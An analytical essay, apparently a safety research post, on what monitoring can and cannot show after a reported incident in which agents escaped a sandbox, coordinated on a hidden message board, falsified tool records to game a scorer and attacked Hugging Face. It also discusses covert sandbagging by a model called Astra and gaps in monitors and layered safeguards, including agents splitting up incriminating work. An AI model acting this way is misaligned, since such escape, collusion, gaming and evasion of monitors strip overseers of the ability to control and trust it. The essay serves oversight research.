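Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of a message board the agents had improvised. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

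The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Their reasoning showed that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information about the scorer. Someone who saw only their actions, which included downloading private datasets, might have thought they were trying to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that the main motive was the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Knowing the motive matters for prevention, because guarding the answers more closely would do little about agents that already have them.

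The investigators could learn this because the agents did not tamper with their reasoning. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of tool use, mostly small and obvious tests of the technique, but the agents didn't seem interested in manipulating their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The agents' reasoning was legible by default, and it might not have stayed that way if they had thought harder about who could read it.

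Even when transcripts are readable, a large incident can produce more text than people can read, and the model that reads it for them may not be trustworthy. In this investigation, the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Instances of Sol also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argues that this method would "fail catastrophically" if the models were scheming together. That seems right, since Sol would then have the same reason to hide things as the agents it was reading about.

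The investigators also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away. They therefore couldn't test whether new agents would still attack after being told that nobody would check how they got their flags, and they had to take the original agents' stated reasons largely on trust. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier called for investigations into what "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope of this investigation.

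### Replaying the attack

In October 2026 OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. According to Business Today, this was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

The replay is good evidence that the new system would catch a repeat of this attack, but weaker evidence that it would catch other attacks. A commenter on the LessWrong post quotes OpenAI as saying it had improved the monitor's recall on these types of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". The replay therefore partly tested the monitor on behaviour OpenAI had tuned it to find.

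An incident in September is more persuasive in this respect because it happened live. A model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But neither result shows how the system would do against a model that was hiding its reasoning. Nor does either show how much the chain of thought contributed, since the system also reads tool use and internal activity.

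### Ruling out hidden aims

The Hugging Face investigators also searched for signs that the agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, and found only rare and weak ones. This finding is less secure than the one about the scorer, because it depends on what the agents didn't write. Wijk and colleagues say their scans can't rule out stronger examples.

A tested limit on concealment would make such an absence more informative. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a hidden aim, and *c* the chance that a model with one would keep it out of every transcript that people read. If all the transcripts are clean, the chance of a hidden aim becomes:

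pc / (pc + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model without one always produces clean transcripts. If a model with a hidden aim would produce clean transcripts 90% of the time, seeing them lowers the chance of a hidden aim only to 9.1%. If it would do so 5% of the time, seeing them lowers the chance to about 0.6%. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so the difference comes from how good the model is at hiding its aim.

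Without such a test, a developer's experience that its models rarely try to hide anything may be weak evidence for a low *c*. The developer may have observed only models without a hidden aim, while *c* describes a model that has one and might behave differently.

### Could Astra be hiding a dangerous capability?

OpenAI's safeguards for a model depend partly on how well it does in tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry but not as "Critical", the level above, because Astra did not exceed the Critical threshold on any of four newer tests. OpenAI also concludes that Astra falls short of High in AI self-improvement. These conclusions are reliable only if Astra's scores reflect what it can do.

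OpenAI already corrects for low scores caused by a model refusing to answer. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Counting its refusals as correct answers raised its score to 90%, above the baseline. OpenAI could make this correction because refusals are easy to see, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like a mistake.

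Another test has 108 questions about faults in laboratory procedures. Astra scored 45% after the correction, about ten correct answers short of the 54% threshold. When OpenAI told Astra to fail a different set of questions, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, which would be about 17 questions on this test. A small amount of sandbagging could therefore change a result. This isn't evidence that Astra held back on the laboratory test, and a higher score wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision, because Astra's scores on the other three tests at that level were already above their thresholds.

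Reading the reasoning would help if deliberate failures usually showed up there. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model gave a particular wrong answer on purpose. If a monitor that catches 99% of deliberate failures doesn't flag the answer, that chance falls to about 0.05%. If the monitor catches only 11%, the top of the range OpenAI reported for Astra after telling the model to hide its sandbagging, the chance falls only to about 4.5%.

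A monitor has more chances to catch deliberate failure over a whole test than on a single question. If Astra failed ten questions deliberately and the monitor had an independent 11% chance of catching each, it would raise at least one correct flag 69% of the time. But the chances probably aren't independent, since a model that hides its intent well on one question may do so on the next. A single flag would also be hard to tell from a false alarm. On coding tasks, the monitor that read only the reasoning caught nothing, so more tasks wouldn't have helped.

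OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly, so reasoning with no sign of sandbagging can't show that a low score is genuine. A developer could instead train a copy of the model to do well on similar questions and see whether its score rises by more than new learning could plausibly explain. It could also give the model matched tasks with different descriptions, as OpenAI later did when it found that Astra did worse on coding tasks described as safety research. This second test would fail if the model recognised the dangerous subject under both descriptions.

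### Relying on a monitor to stop a model

In the Astra card, OpenAI says the main value of misalignment monitoring is greater visibility into misbehaviour. Default legibility is enough for that. OpenAI also calls monitoring an extra layer of protection against misaligned behaviour "that is detected", so this protection doesn't cover behaviour the monitor misses. To rely on the monitor against a model trying to evade it, OpenAI needs to know how much misbehaviour such a model would get past it.

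The evidence a safety argument needs depends on how many chances the monitor has to catch the model before the damage is done. Suppose the monitor has a 5% chance of catching an evading model at each step. A harmful act that takes one step would succeed unnoticed 95% of the time. If the monitor's chances at each step were independent, an act that takes 60 steps would succeed unnoticed less than 5% of the time. A long attack by hundreds of agents, like the one on Hugging Face, should therefore be much easier to catch than a single bad command.

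Treating the monitor's checks as independent is a generous assumption. If a monitor accepts a model's innocent explanation at the first step, it may keep accepting it, and then 60 checks are little more likely to catch the attempt than one. Developers should therefore measure how often a monitor catches a whole attempt, rather than calculate this from its success on individual steps.

One commenter on the LessWrong post thinks good monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack quickly, but worries about later ones. Agents might divide up the incriminating work so that no single transcript revealed it. Staff might also see so many alerts about hacking that they stopped reading the transcripts. Another commenter replies that an alert could describe the whole situation, including the unauthorised message board and the attack on an outside company, which would be hard to dismiss as routine.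 This is a fair answer for the July transcripts, where most agents wrote plainly about what they were doing. It is less convincing if agents divide up the work, because a monitor that reads one transcript at a time may not see the whole situation.

### Harms that need no written reasoning

Some harmful acts, such as deleting a file, slanting a recommendation, or picking the wrong answer on purpose, need no written reasoning, just as the leap-year shortcut doesn't. Testing whether a model can disguise its written reasoning doesn't help with these acts, because the model may not write any reasoning for them.

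Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI says that when a model works without a chain of thought, monitors can effectively check only its actions, and that it doesn't currently plan to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning. Users therefore can't choose to remove this evidence, but Astra sometimes leaves its chain of thought empty anyway.

For highly destructive acts, the model's actions may be enough evidence, and the developer can require a person's approval before such acts. Slanted advice and sandbagging are the hard cases because each action looks acceptable on its own. To detect them, the developer can compare outcomes over many runs or examine the model's internals.

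OpenAI's monitoring system starts with *activation probes*, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity while it works. Probes work even if the model writes nothing, but they must be trained on examples of the relevant pattern. Most known examples of sandbagging come from models that researchers told to fail, and a model that decided to fail by itself might have different internal activity. An argument based on probes therefore needs its own tests on a model with a reason to evade the probes.

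OpenAI says it is still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought, and mentions "confessions" as another possible method. When Astra came out, Tomek Korbak wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was a core part of OpenAI's strategy and "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

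### What a test of inability should state

An inability argument claims that a model couldn't do something harmful even if it tried. A developer who argues that a model can't hide its reasoning should first explain what incentive the model had to hide it and how the testers know that it tried. OpenAI told Sol to sandbag on coding tasks, but Sol didn't do worse, so OpenAI had no deliberate failures on which to measure the monitor's recall. OpenAI could have truthfully reported that Sol never sandbagged unnoticed on those tasks, but that would have been no evidence that Sol couldn't.

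The method of elicitation matters just as much. When OpenAI's sabotage tests gave Astra step-by-step guidance on the sabotage, it was better at evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. Yong and colleagues showed with a much smaller model that training can bring out more than instructions can, so a test that used only prompts measures only what prompts can bring out.

The developer should also give a *margin*, the distance between the test result and the point at which the safety argument would fail. OpenAI told Astra to escape from a sandbox during 40 coding tasks and saw no successful evasion of a monitor with full access. If the trials were independent, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 7%. More runs would lower this figure, but repeating a task helps less than adding a new one. Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the model could do after escaping.

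Finally, the result needs a date, a model version and a description of the setting. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. A test on separate coding tasks doesn't necessarily apply to an agent that runs continuously. The UK AI Security Institute has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a long task. The institute also found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research without being told to, but OpenAI's researchers later noticed Astra covertly underperforming on such research. The two findings are compatible, because the settings differed and the underperformance may not have been deliberate sabotage, but the first would be misleading without a description of its setting.

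An adequate statement might look like this invented one:

> In October 2026 we trained a copy of version 3.1 to hide sabotage from our monitor, rewarding it whenever it succeeded. We then gave it 600 new coding tasks. It attempted sabotage in all of them, and the monitor caught every attempt. We estimate that its evasion rate on tasks like these is below 0.5%. Our argument for releasing the model would hold for evasion rates up to 5%. We will repeat the test if we retrain the model, change the monitor or let the model work for more than a day at a time.

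Someone who disagrees with this can say which part they reject. They might think the training was too short, the tasks were too similar to count as 600 trials, or 5% is too high.

### Can layers make up for an imperfect test?

Developers can reasonably reply that no test can prove a model is unable to hide its intent, so requiring proof would rule out every deployment. A safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable, and several imperfect safeguards together might make it so. OpenAI makes a similar argument for Astra, though it says "there is no substitute" for the model's alignment.

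How much the layers add depends on how the developer arranges them. Suppose there are three layers, each catching 70% of harmful attempts, and their mistakes are independent. If all three examine every attempt and any of them can raise the alarm, only 2.7% get through. But if each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, all three must catch an attempt to stop it, and 66% get through. Developers with millions of transcripts need to reduce false alarms, and the second arrangement helps with that, but it misses more harmful attempts.

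OpenAI's system seems to work at least partly in the second way. OpenAI designed the first layer of its production monitoring to have higher recall than the second, which sets priorities. On coding tasks where Astra was covertly sandbagging, the first layer flagged about 2% of the failures. Later layers could do little if they received only the flagged failures.

Layered evidence works well for some harms and poorly for others. An agent trying to destroy data has to get past alignment training, access controls, a monitor of its actions and perhaps a person who approves them, and these safeguards fail for fairly different reasons. Covert sandbagging gets past most of them at once because it needs no forbidden access and involves no suspicious action. The developer then has to rely on the model's alignment, but a sandbagging model could also distort the tests of its alignment.

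A developer in this position can still deploy a model without claiming that its low scores are genuine, by applying the safeguards that a higher score would have required. OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology, where it treats Astra as High even though further laboratory studies might show that it isn't. Doing the same for the Critical level would be far more burdensome, which makes it tempting to trust a low score at that level.
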